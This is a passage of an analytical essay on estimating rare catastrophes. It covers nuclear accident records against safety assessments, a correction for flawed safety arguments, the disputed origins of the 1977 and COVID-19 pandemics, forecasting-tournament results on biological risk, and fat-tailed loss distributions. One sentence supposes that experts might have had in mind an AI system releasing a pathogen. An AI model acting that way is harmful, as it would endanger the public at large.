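|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Mainly failures inside the plant | 1 in 20,000 |
| Typical assessments of water-cooled reactors | Varies | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Cooper and Kuritzky, plant as it was in 2012 | All hazards | 1 in 8,000 |
| Fiely and colleagues, AP1000 | Failures inside the plant | 1 in 2.5 million |
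| Fiely and colleagues, AP1000 | The same, plus floods, fires and earthquakes | 1 in 450,000 |
| Accident record to about 2012 | Everything that happened | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Accident record to 2026 | Everything that happened | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 4,200 |

The record is consistent with the more pessimistic assessments. If the average risk were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about two core-damage accidents in 21,000 reactor-years, with a 35% chance of three or more. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 800. Some reactors may be that safe, but the world's reactors as a whole have not been.

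Large releases fit the assessments less well. Sornette and colleagues would have expected about 0.1 large releases by 2012 at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the high end of the typical range. There were two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or four if we count each Fukushima reactor separately. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents. The estimates also don't apply to Chernobyl's type of reactor.

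### Accidents costing more than a billion dollars

Because there have been few major accidents, Sornette and colleagues examined smaller ones as well. They used a list of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009 that each killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled the list from historical archives and news reports. Sornette's team compared the frequency of losses of each size with a curve from the safety studies of the 1970s. Events costing more than $1 billion had happened about a hundred times as often as the curve implied.

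The 1975 estimate of how often core damage would occur was only four to ten times lower than the rate observed up to 2012, so most of the hundredfold gap probably comes from how bad accidents became after they started. Sornette and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an accident, at each stage, either stops or continues and does more damage than before. The model matches the old safety curve with a 90% chance of continuing at each stage and damage growing by 5% each time, and it matches the actual losses with a 95% chance and 10% growth.

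These small corrections compound. Under the first set of numbers, an accident has a 0.5% chance of going on for 50 stages, and the last stage does 11 times as much damage as the first event. Under the second, the chance is 7.7% and the last stage does 117 times as much damage as the first event. The model shows that slight optimism can change the result greatly, but not that such optimism caused the gap, because Sornette and colleagues chose both sets of numbers to fit the curves.

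The hundredfold figure is also a poor measure of today's assessments, because the curve is about 50 years old and the list mixes power stations with other nuclear facilities. Sornette and colleagues call their database non-standard and say it is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

Safety engineers reply more generally that many assessments cover only part of the risk. The 1975 study dealt mainly with failures inside a plant running at full power. Later ones often assumed a single reactor in otherwise normal surroundings, but at Fukushima one tsunami disabled several reactors at once. It is unfair to the engineers to compare their partial estimates with a record that includes tsunamis. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that specialists have long treated these figures as a way to find weak points and compare designs, not as the true risk.

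The table supports this. Adding floods, fires and earthquakes multiplies the AP1000 estimate by more than five, and the NRC's all-hazards figure of 1 in 8,000 is close to the rate of core damage the world's reactors have experienced. This is encouraging for the method, but it also means an outsider who sees a very low core-damage figure should ask which hazards it leaves out.

Engineers also point out that reactors have improved after each accident, so the historical rate overstates the present danger. After Fukushima, American plants acquired portable pumps and generators. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues modelled a site as it was in 2012, and note in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (2025) that this equipment and better pump seals would lower the risk there. The NRC also asked operators to re-examine earthquake hazards. Southern Nuclear's *10 CFR 50.54(f) NTIF 2.1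 Seismic PRA Submittal* (2017) estimates that earthquakes have about a 1 in 360,000 chance per year of causing core damage at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

Reactors have plausibly become safer, but the accident record can't yet confirm it. They have run for at least 6,000 reactor-years since 2012 without core damage. By the rule of three, that is compatible with any rate up to 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, which is no lower than the earlier rate. Smaller events became less frequent after Chernobyl, falling from 3.6 a year to just over two, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the proportion that became very costly.

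### When the argument itself is flawed

Engineers can add missing hazards to a model once they know about them. They cannot add a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for such mistakes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, that is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and write P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true. Then

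P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues suppose that a solid-looking argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. This gives

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The probability is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

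A 1 in 1,000 chance that a risk assessment has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. These figures are only a rough guide to risk assessments. Many of the statistical errors were rounding or copying slips that need not change a conclusion, and many flawed papers are not bad enough to retract.

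A flaw can lie in the underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. Checking one of these does not rule out flaws in the others. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The contractor who treated reactor failures as independent in the 1960s also made a modelling error, although according to Bartel the calculations were good.

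Ord and colleagues test their idea on a particle collider in New York State. In 1999 physicists calculated a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, far above the risk the physicists had calculated. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The researchers corrected for this and got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure.

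The collider example shows that experts can miss a serious flaw in an important safety argument, but also that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The danger of an activity if its safety argument fails matters as much as the chance that the argument fails, and is usually harder to estimate.

### Objections

Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong could raise an estimate of one in a billion a great deal, but could hardly lower it. An estimate of 10% could just as well fall as rise, though allowing for flaws would make little difference to it anyway.

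Ord and colleagues argue that a second argument can reduce the chance of error if it is independent of the first. They are answering the more troubling objection that no assessment could reassure anyone, because some chance of error always remains. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only one in a million. This is the same calculation as for the two pumps, and it has the same weakness, because two research groups that rely on the same data or share an assumption can make the same error.

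Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil, for example, will not destroy the world. They say that no plausible mechanism connects the two, and that refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the risks cancel out. This argument does not apply to a laboratory working with a potential pandemic pathogen, because the route from an infected worker to a pandemic is well understood.

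Finally, they accept that their own argument might be wrong. They calculate that even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, applies the argument to lawsuits over dangerous experiments. Johnson advises judges to consider who made the assessment and how many debatable steps it involved, rather than rely on very small probabilities. Fouchier's figure deserves caution on both counts, since he was assessing his own laboratory and several of his steps were debatable. But Ord and colleagues expect the desire for a particular answer to affect people who warn of danger as well as people who promise safety.

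### Once in 33 billion years, corrected

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Fouchier's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the yearly risk from the laboratory is 1 in 10,000. The formula gives

P(X) = (0.9 × 1/33,000,000,000) + (0.1 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1/100,000

This is about 330,000 times Fouchier's figure. If the resulting pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, the highest estimate in the debate, expected deaths per laboratory-year would rise from 0.05 to 16,000. The first term is so small that the total would barely change if Fouchier had calculated 33 million years instead of 33 billion.

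Both inputs are judgements. The 10% is meant to reflect an argument with several arbitrary factors, and nobody has measured how often such arguments fail. The 1 in 10,000 is the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculated range, so the corrected figure is a weighted average of the two sides' estimates, with 90% of the weight on Fouchier's. The next table shows how much the result depends on these choices.

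| Chance of a serious flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1 million | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The results differ by a factor of 50,000, so the calculation does not establish that the laboratory's true risk is 1 in 100,000. Some flaws would change the estimate much less than others. Allowing for a few unnoticed infections, for instance, raises Fouchier's figure only to about 1 in 13 million.

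The correction does show that 1 in 33 billion is not a believable estimate of the overall risk. Even the lowest figure in the table is 330 times higher. If the risk would be 1 in 10,000 were the argument wrong, the chance that it is wrong would have to be below about 1 in 3 million to keep the risk from possible flaws under 1 in 33 billion. Nobody could be that sure of an argument like Fouchier's.

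Fiely and colleagues had a similar problem with the AP1000 reactor. When the calculated risk from ordinary failures is very small, engineers can no longer ignore meteorites, solar flares and volcanic super-eruptions. A rough, cautious calculation put the chance of a meteorite devastating any given site at about 1 in 16 million a year. On Fouchier's figures, that is 2,000 times the chance of an onward transmission from his laboratory. A meteorite strike on the laboratory would not necessarily start an epidemic, but an estimate as low as Fouchier's can be trusted only if it omits almost no hazards.

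The same correction should apply to reactors. If the AP1000 assessment has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk in that case is 1 in 5,000, roughly the historical rate, the estimate rises about tenfold, from 1 in 450,000 to about 1 in 45,000. For an older reactor with an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the increase is only about 10%. The accident record for reactors suggests how high the risk could be if the model is wrong, which limits the correction. For laboratories working with potential pandemic pathogens, the main evidence about that risk is another disputed calculation.

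### What a laboratory fault tree would need

A fault tree for a laboratory would start with an infected worker in the community and work backwards through exposures, failed protective equipment and missed symptoms. Gryphon Scientific's model of how accidents infect people was a step in this direction. Its main difficulty was human error. According to *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (Klotz, 2019), Gryphon found so little laboratory data on this that it turned to data from transport, chemical plants and nuclear power.

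Klotz's analysis gives a rough breakdown of the human errors in accident reports to NIH: 68% were slips in carrying out a task, 25% were failures to follow or apply rules, and 3% came from a lack of knowledge. Nearly half of the slips were needle pricks and similar injuries, and most of the rest were spills and dropped containers.

These percentages show what share of accidents each error caused, but a fault tree requires the probability that someone makes the error each time they do the task. Suppose five workers each carry out 1,000 procedures a year in which a slip could expose them. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 means five exposures a year, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one every two years. Analysts can use data from nuclear and chemical plants to estimate how often people misread a dial, but those data are a weaker guide to how often people slip when handling an infected animal in two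 pairs of gloves. To measure that rate, laboratories would have to count procedures as well as accidents.

Some accidents also go unreported. Klotz argues that this should not distort the share due to human error, because it reduces the number of errors and the total number of accidents alike. That is true only if people report their own mistakes as readily as broken equipment, which seems doubtful when some institutions fear punishment.

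The model would also have to include failures that defeat several protections at once. In 2004, three American researchers probably caught tularaemia, though tests confirmed only one case. They were working with what they believed was a weakened vaccine strain, but someone had unknowingly contaminated their stock with a virulent one. Because of that single error, they were working at BSL-2 instead of BSL-3 and had no reason to suspect an infection. Multiplying separate failure rates for containment, protective equipment and vigilance would have made this accident look far less likely than it was.

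Quarantine also depends on how people behave. Klotz describes a junior scientist at the Soviet Vektor laboratory who caught Marburg virus in 1990. He felt unwell but went home without telling the laboratory's medical service, and he entertained ten guests the next day. Nobody else became infected, but an assessment that assumed prompt isolation would have been wrong about his behavior.

The hardest part would be accounting for causes that nobody has identified. Most infections in the NIH reports had no known cause, so a tree built only from known causes could leave out most of the ways workers become infected. Laboratories could partly check the model within a year or two, because a model that predicts rare infections also predicts common events, such as needle pricks and spills, which they can compare with their own records. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of test for any assessment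 of a rare disaster. However, a good match for needle pricks would reveal little about how often an infected worker starts an epidemic.

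## Probability as judgement: disputed origins and expert forecasts

Analysts cannot determine from accident records or engineering models how often an infected laboratory worker starts a pandemic, so they use judgement. Several numbers in the estimates of laboratory risk were already judgements, including Fouchier's factor of 10 for better containment.

A probability of this kind is a degree of belief, or credence. The influenza pandemic of 1977 happened once, and it either began in a laboratory or did not, so there is no frequency to measure. A person with a 20% credence in a laboratory origin would think 20 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if a laboratory was the source. Credences can still be good or bad. If someone gives 20% to a hundred claims and about twenty prove true, the credences are well calibrated.

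Bayes' rule says how a credence should change with evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose someone gives a laboratory origin odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and then learns something eight times as likely after a leak as after a natural outbreak. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. People who accept this rule can still disagree widely, because they start from different odds and judge the evidence differently.

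Williams and colleagues point out that analysts who ask people for judgements no longer have to interpret scarce data, but do have to decide whether those people are reliable and representative.

### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza stopped circulating in people in 1957, when another type replaced it. H1N1 came back in north-eastern China in May 1977, and by November it was spreading in the Soviet Union. Nearly all the patients were under 25, because older people had been exposed to the virus before 1957 and still had some immunity.

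The 1977 influenza virus was almost genetically identical to strains collected in 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. Influenza changes steadily as it passes from person to person, so 27 years of unnoticed spread should have produced many differences. A dormant infection could in theory have preserved the virus, but *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* notes that nobody has found a dormant phase in influenza. The obvious remaining explanation is that the virus had been stored in a freezer.

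How the virus left the freezer is less clear. It may have infected a laboratory worker or spread from a trial of a live vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues report that many samples from the outbreak, though not all, were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of the weakened viruses in live influenza vaccines. There was also a motive for vaccine work. After swine influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an American army base, the United States planned mass vaccination in 1976, and a Chinese or Soviet facility might have thawed an old strain in response. A vaccine trial that went wrong would be a product failure, like the Cutter polio vaccine, rather than an escape.

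Some researchers are unconvinced by either account. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* calls the origin "in fact unknown" and points to one gene segment that looks more like a strain from 1947. This seriously weakens the idea that somebody thawed a single 1950 strain, though a freezer can hold a mixed strain too. The same article argues that the laboratory responsible would have admitted it by now. This argument is much weaker, since Moscow took thirteen years to admit the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* also describes the frozen-sample theory as unconfirmed.

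The evidence for natural explanations is weaker. In 2006, researchers who had found H1N1 in meltwater from Siberian lakes proposed that migratory birds had carried the virus. Two years later, critics showed that the meltwater strain had come from a laboratory. A high probability that the virus came from storage seems justified, but the evidence gives little basis for dividing that probability between an accident and a vaccine trial.

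The death toll, about 700,000 worldwide by one estimate, is just as uncertain. Dhawan and colleagues report that the excess deaths were mostly among older people, even though most patients were young. Another type of influenza circulating at the same time may have caused some of the deaths. But even if the toll were only a tenth of that estimate, a 10% credence in a laboratory accident would give 7,000 expected deaths, over three times the highest figure for all the undisputed accidents.

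### The market and the laboratory

Doctors first noticed COVID-19 in Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, in December 2019. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the Huanan Seafood Market, where traders sold live wild mammals. The city also has the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's main centres for research on SARS-like coronaviruses.

The case for the market rests largely on two papers published in *Science* in 2022. Worobey and colleagues found that the homes of early patients clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known connection to it, and that swabs containing the virus came mainly from the part where live mammals were sold. Pekar and colleagues argued that the virus had probably passed from animals to people twice, which would be hard to explain by a single infected laboratory worker. SARS is also a strong precedent, since it reached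 people through the wildlife trade.

Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, sets out the main objections to a market origin. All 457 animal samples from the market tested negative, though supporters of the market origin reply that traders had removed the live mammals before sampling. The amount of virus in the market's swabs rose with the amount of human DNA but not with the DNA of any suspected animal host. Many of the early patients had no link to the market, and those who did carried a version of the virus further from its natural relatives than versions found elsewhere in the city. Weissman also argues that correcting errors in Pekar's paper reverses its conclusion.

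Supporters of a laboratory origin point out that the closest known relatives of the virus live in bats more than 1,000 kilometres from Wuhan, in southern China and neighbouring countries, and that the institute collected and studied such viruses. In 2018 the institute took part in a proposal called DEFUSE, which asked an American defence agency to fund experiments on them. The agency turned it down, but Weissman thinks similar work probably went ahead. The institute also closed a database that might have shown which viruses it held. Before the pandemic, SARS had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

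Both explanations lack decisive evidence. Nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak, and Chinese authorities reported negative results from more than 80,000 samples. Nobody has shown that the institute had the virus or a close enough ancestor of it, and US intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they had no indication that it did.

### What officials and experts believe

Official bodies disagree, and most of them are unsure. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but the group could not rule out a leak because China had not shared information it had requested. In the 2023 report, four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates their analysis, favoured a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin.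 The CIA joined those two in January 2025, with low confidence. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95% in 2020.

The dispute is now thoroughly political. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as established. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released the documents in June 2026. She said they showed that Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease official, had influenced the agencies' assessments and later denied it under oath. If the allegation is true, the assessments that favoured a natural origin deserve less weight, but it would add no evidence about the virus itself.

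Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which most experts, unlike the White House, thought a natural origin likely, while roughly 20% gave a probability above 50% to some other origin. The 20% is a share of experts, not the probability of a leak, and the majority would include both a respondent who gave a leak a 45% chance and one who gave it 1%.

### Odds of 1,100 to 1

In an analysis published in October 2026, Weissman compares a natural origin of any kind with a leak from research like that in the DEFUSE proposal, and attempts to express the evidence as a single number.

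Weissman first estimates the probability of a natural outbreak and of a laboratory leak in a single year, before considering any evidence about COVID-19. For a natural outbreak of a new SARS-like disease, he uses 1 in 20, because SARS was the only one in about twenty years. For a leak, he multiplies an 80% chance that the research went ahead, a 10% chance that it produced a highly transmissible virus, and a 10% chance per year that this virus would escape. He puts the result at about 1 in 140, although the three factors make 1 in 125. His figures give starting odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of a natural origin.

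Five pieces of evidence then change the odds. The last column shows the effect of allowing for error in the starting odds. Weissman does this by averaging the probability of a leak over a wide range of starting odds, which pulls extreme results towards even odds.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio in favour of a leak | Odds so far | Odds after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first outbreak was in Wuhan | 80 | 11 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
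| Nobody has found an animal host | 3.5 | 40 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| The virus seemed well adapted to people from the start | 3 | 120 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| One feature of its genetic sequence | 3 | 400 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Another feature of the sequence | 3 | 1,100 to 1 | 85 to 1 |

Odds of 85 to 1 correspond to a probability of almost 99%. They come mostly from the outbreak's location. Weissman thinks a leak of this kind had an 80% chance of starting in Wuhan, while a natural outbreak had only a 1% chance of starting there, roughly the city's share of the urban population in the countries where such viruses live.

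The assumed leak rate of 10% a year is open to challenge because it is 50 times the infection rate in the US select-agent records and twice the highest rate that the US BSL-3 records plausibly support. Weissman chose it because the participants planned to do much of the work at BSL-2 and SARS had escaped several times. Using the select-agent rate of 0.2% would lower the final odds before averaging to 22 to 1, and the odds based only on the city and the missing host to slightly below even. The calculation also does not account separately for an infected worker who infects nobody. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, only 42% of infections led to a sizeable outbreak even without routine testing, and multiplying by that figure would more than halve the odds.

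Weissman's calculation treats missing evidence unevenly. It lowers the odds of a natural origin by a factor of 3.5 because no animal host has been found, but it doesn't lower the odds of a leak because the virus hasn't been found in the institute's records. Weissman could reply that an institute with something to hide would have hidden the records, and he mentions the closed database without giving it a factor. But then the answer depends on how likely a cover-up is, which the calculation leaves out.

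The most important disagreement is over how strongly the market outbreak supports a natural origin. Weissman estimates that a large outbreak at a market is about 15 times as likely if the virus began there as if a visitor brought it in. The estimate is based on Beijing, Singapore and Bangkok, where the virus broke out at a market after a quiet period. About 40 Asian cities are as large as Singapore, and three in 40 is roughly 1 in 13. The comparison is rough, because those outbreaks happened during a pandemic, when travellers were repeatedly bringing the virus into cities and health officials were looking for it. Supporters of a natural origin think it would be a far greater coincidence for the first known cluster in a city the size of Wuhan to occur at one of the few places selling live wild mammals. Weissman acknowledges that the Bayesian analyses favouring a natural origin use a huge likelihood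 ratio for this coincidence, and says that without it they would favour a leak. Both judges favoured a natural origin in a $100,000 debate that the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2024.

Several of these changes together could overturn Weissman's result, but no single one would unless the market cluster deserves a very large factor. Using the select-agent rate and halving all five likelihood ratios would leave odds of about 3 to 2 in favour of nature. Weissman's averaging doesn't protect against this, because it starts from his own likelihood ratios and several of them could be too high at once. He also chose which evidence to include after seeing it, which he recognises can introduce bias. The analysis is useful because it shows where people disagree, but 99% is much more confidence than its inputs support.

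### Multiplying a death toll by a credence

The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are those above the number that would normally have occurred, so they include people who died because hospitals were full. The estimate leaves out deaths after 2021. Multiplying it by the probability assigned to a laboratory origin gives the expected deaths from this one possible accident.

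| Credence in a laboratory origin | Expected deaths | Compared with 2,000 deaths, the highest figure for undisputed laboratory accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 745,000 | 370 times as many |
| 20% | 3 million | 1,500 times as many |
| 50% | 7.5 million | 3,700 times as many |

Even for someone who is 95% sure that COVID-19 came from animals, the remaining 5% chance of a laboratory origin therefore implies an expected death toll far higher than that of all undisputed laboratory accidents combined. This expected toll is also more than twice the combined deaths from Chernobyl, Bhopal and Banqiao, using the highest estimate for each. That person would have to be more than 99.98% sure of an animal origin to bring the expected toll below 2,000.

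None of this is evidence that a laboratory caused the pandemic. A laboratory accident caused either all of these deaths or none of them, and the figure of 745,000 is an average of these two possibilities, weighted by how likely a person thinks each one is. It is useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing accidents, where the consequences of being wrong matter, but it doesn't belong in a list of what accidents have done. The size of the toll also has no bearing on how likely a laboratory origin is, since a pandemic from a market would have killed just as many people.

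An analyst can easily reason in a circle here by counting COVID-19 as a fifth of a laboratory pandemic, using it to raise the estimated rate of such pandemics, and then citing the higher rate as evidence that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Weissman avoids this by leaving COVID-19 out of the starting odds.

Although the dispute is bitter, the choice of credence affects expected deaths less than the choice among published risk estimates. Raising the credence from 5% to 50% multiplies expected deaths by ten, whereas published estimates of the danger from a year of high-risk influenza research differ by a factor of 200,000, even excluding Fouchier's.

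### The Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters face the same problem. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the results on biological risks. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade each other and then revised their forecasts.

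In one question, superforecasters and biological risk experts estimated how many laboratory escapes would each kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. The median answer was 0.68 among superforecasters and 0.5 among the experts. Fractions make sense here because the organisers planned to weight each disputed outbreak by the probability, as judged by a panel of experts, that it came from a laboratory. An outbreak with a 30% probability would count as 0.3 of an escape.

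Over 28 years, these answers amount to about 2.4% and 1.8% a year for the whole world. No undisputed accident is known for certain to have killed that many people, so the forecasters must have relied on more than the accepted record. Someone who gives a laboratory accident a 50% chance of having caused the 1977 pandemic and a 20% chance of having caused COVID-19 would count 0.7 expected escapes in the 45 years before the tournament. That is 1.6% a year, which is close to both forecasts. Participants also disagreed about whether to count suspected escapes. The forecasts may therefore largely reflect opinions about the two disputed pandemics. If so, they are not independent evidence about laboratories.

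Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance of much larger disasters. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reproduces the medians from the organisers' full report for the chance that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

| Type of pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
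| Genetically engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not genetically engineered | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. A 1.5% chance of at least that many deaths by 2050 means at least 43,000 expected deaths a year from engineered pathogens, and the experts' 8% means at least 230,000. These figures can't be treated as forecasts of laboratory accidents, because an engineered pathogen could be released deliberately and an accident could release a natural pathogen kept in a laboratory.

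The experts and superforecasters disagreed more as the disasters got worse. The experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill 1% of humanity by 2100 was two and a half times the superforecasters'. It was about four times as high for a pathogen that kills 10% (3% against 0.8%) and a hundred times as high for human extinction (1% against 0.01%). Only seven biological risk experts completed the final survey that asked the last two questions, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. Williams warns that these experts are unlikely to be representative of the field.

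The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 80 million by then. Medians from different questions need not be consistent, and some experts may have been thinking of accidents. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that the experts may have been thinking of something the tournament did not ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

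Forecasts about natural pandemics show how much judgement can change an estimate. Most teams started from a historical rate implying a 20% to 24% chance that a natural pathogen would kill 1% of humanity by 2100. The final medians were between a sixth and two-fifths of that, mainly because participants expected modern medicine to help.

### AI and the volume of laboratory work

A later survey by the same institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI would change the danger. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching teams of experts on a test of problem-solving in virology. Most participants didn't expect those abilities before 2030, but AI already had some of them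 when the institute announced the results. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

"Human-caused" covers both accidents and attacks, and the survey's headline figures do not separate them. Attacks probably explain much of the increase. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only deliberate epidemics and finds that AI assistance could raise their yearly probability from 0.15% to 1%. Subtracting one set of figures from the other would not give the risk of accidents, because they come from different people using different methods.

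In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), Sudarshan and Hersman argue that AI will let more people carry out more ambitious experiments, and do so faster, which may increase the total number of accidents. They are especially concerned about hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety training. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) makes a similar case. Koblentz (2024) had already told the US Senate that the growing number of maximum-containment laboratories was increasing the risk of research accidents.

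Sudarshan and Hersman do not estimate the size of the effect. If the volume of work triples, the number of accidents increases unless the accident rate for each piece of work falls by at least two-thirds. AI might lower the rate by moving work to robots, since human slips, such as needle pricks, cause a large share of recorded accidents. New and untrained workers would raise it. Much of the extra work will involve harmless organisms, so the total number of experiments is a poor guide to the danger of a pandemic. Sudarshan and Hersman propose a central register of accidents and near misses that covers work done with AI. If the register also recorded the amount of work, it would show whether the accident rate was rising or falling.

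### Checking forecasts of rare events

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasts like these are difficult to test because feedback takes decades and it is hard to find short-term events that show who is right about the long term.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the Persuasion Tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's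 forecast, which is a good reason to prefer medians to any one expert's opinion.

Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Respondents to the later survey made the same mistake. This matters for biological forecasts that depend on the pace of AI progress.

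Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so the results so far do not show whether the pessimists or the optimists are more trustworthy. More questions can be scored in 2030, including one on the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

Waiting longer will do little to show whose forecasts of the rarest events are better. Suppose someone in 2022 was equally inclined to believe the superforecasters' 1.5% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050 and the experts' 8%. These forecasts imply a 98.5% and a 92% chance of no such pandemic, so if none occurs, Bayes' rule raises confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to just under 52%. An engineered pandemic would raise confidence in the experts from 50% to 84%.

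## Fat-tailed losses and why averages mislead

Road crashes kill a few people at a time, so no single crash changes a country's yearly toll much, and last year's total is a good guide to next year's. But a single epidemic can kill more people than all the others of its century, so an average taken from a few decades of records may be far too low even if every count is correct. The same is true of the cost of nuclear accidents.

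### Ten times larger, four times rarer

Statisticians often describe losses like these with a Pareto tail, also called a power law. If the tail begins at size *u*, the probability that an event in the tail is larger than *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*u*/*x*)^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. For a tail that begins at 100,000 deaths, the table shows what share of the epidemics in the tail would exceed higher tolls.

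| Deaths | Share of epidemics at α = 2 | Share of epidemics at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
| More than 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16 |
| More than 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 63 |
| More than 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 250 |

An event ten times larger is a hundred times rarer at α = 2 (10² = 100), but only about four times rarer at α = 0.6 (10^0.6 ≈ 4).

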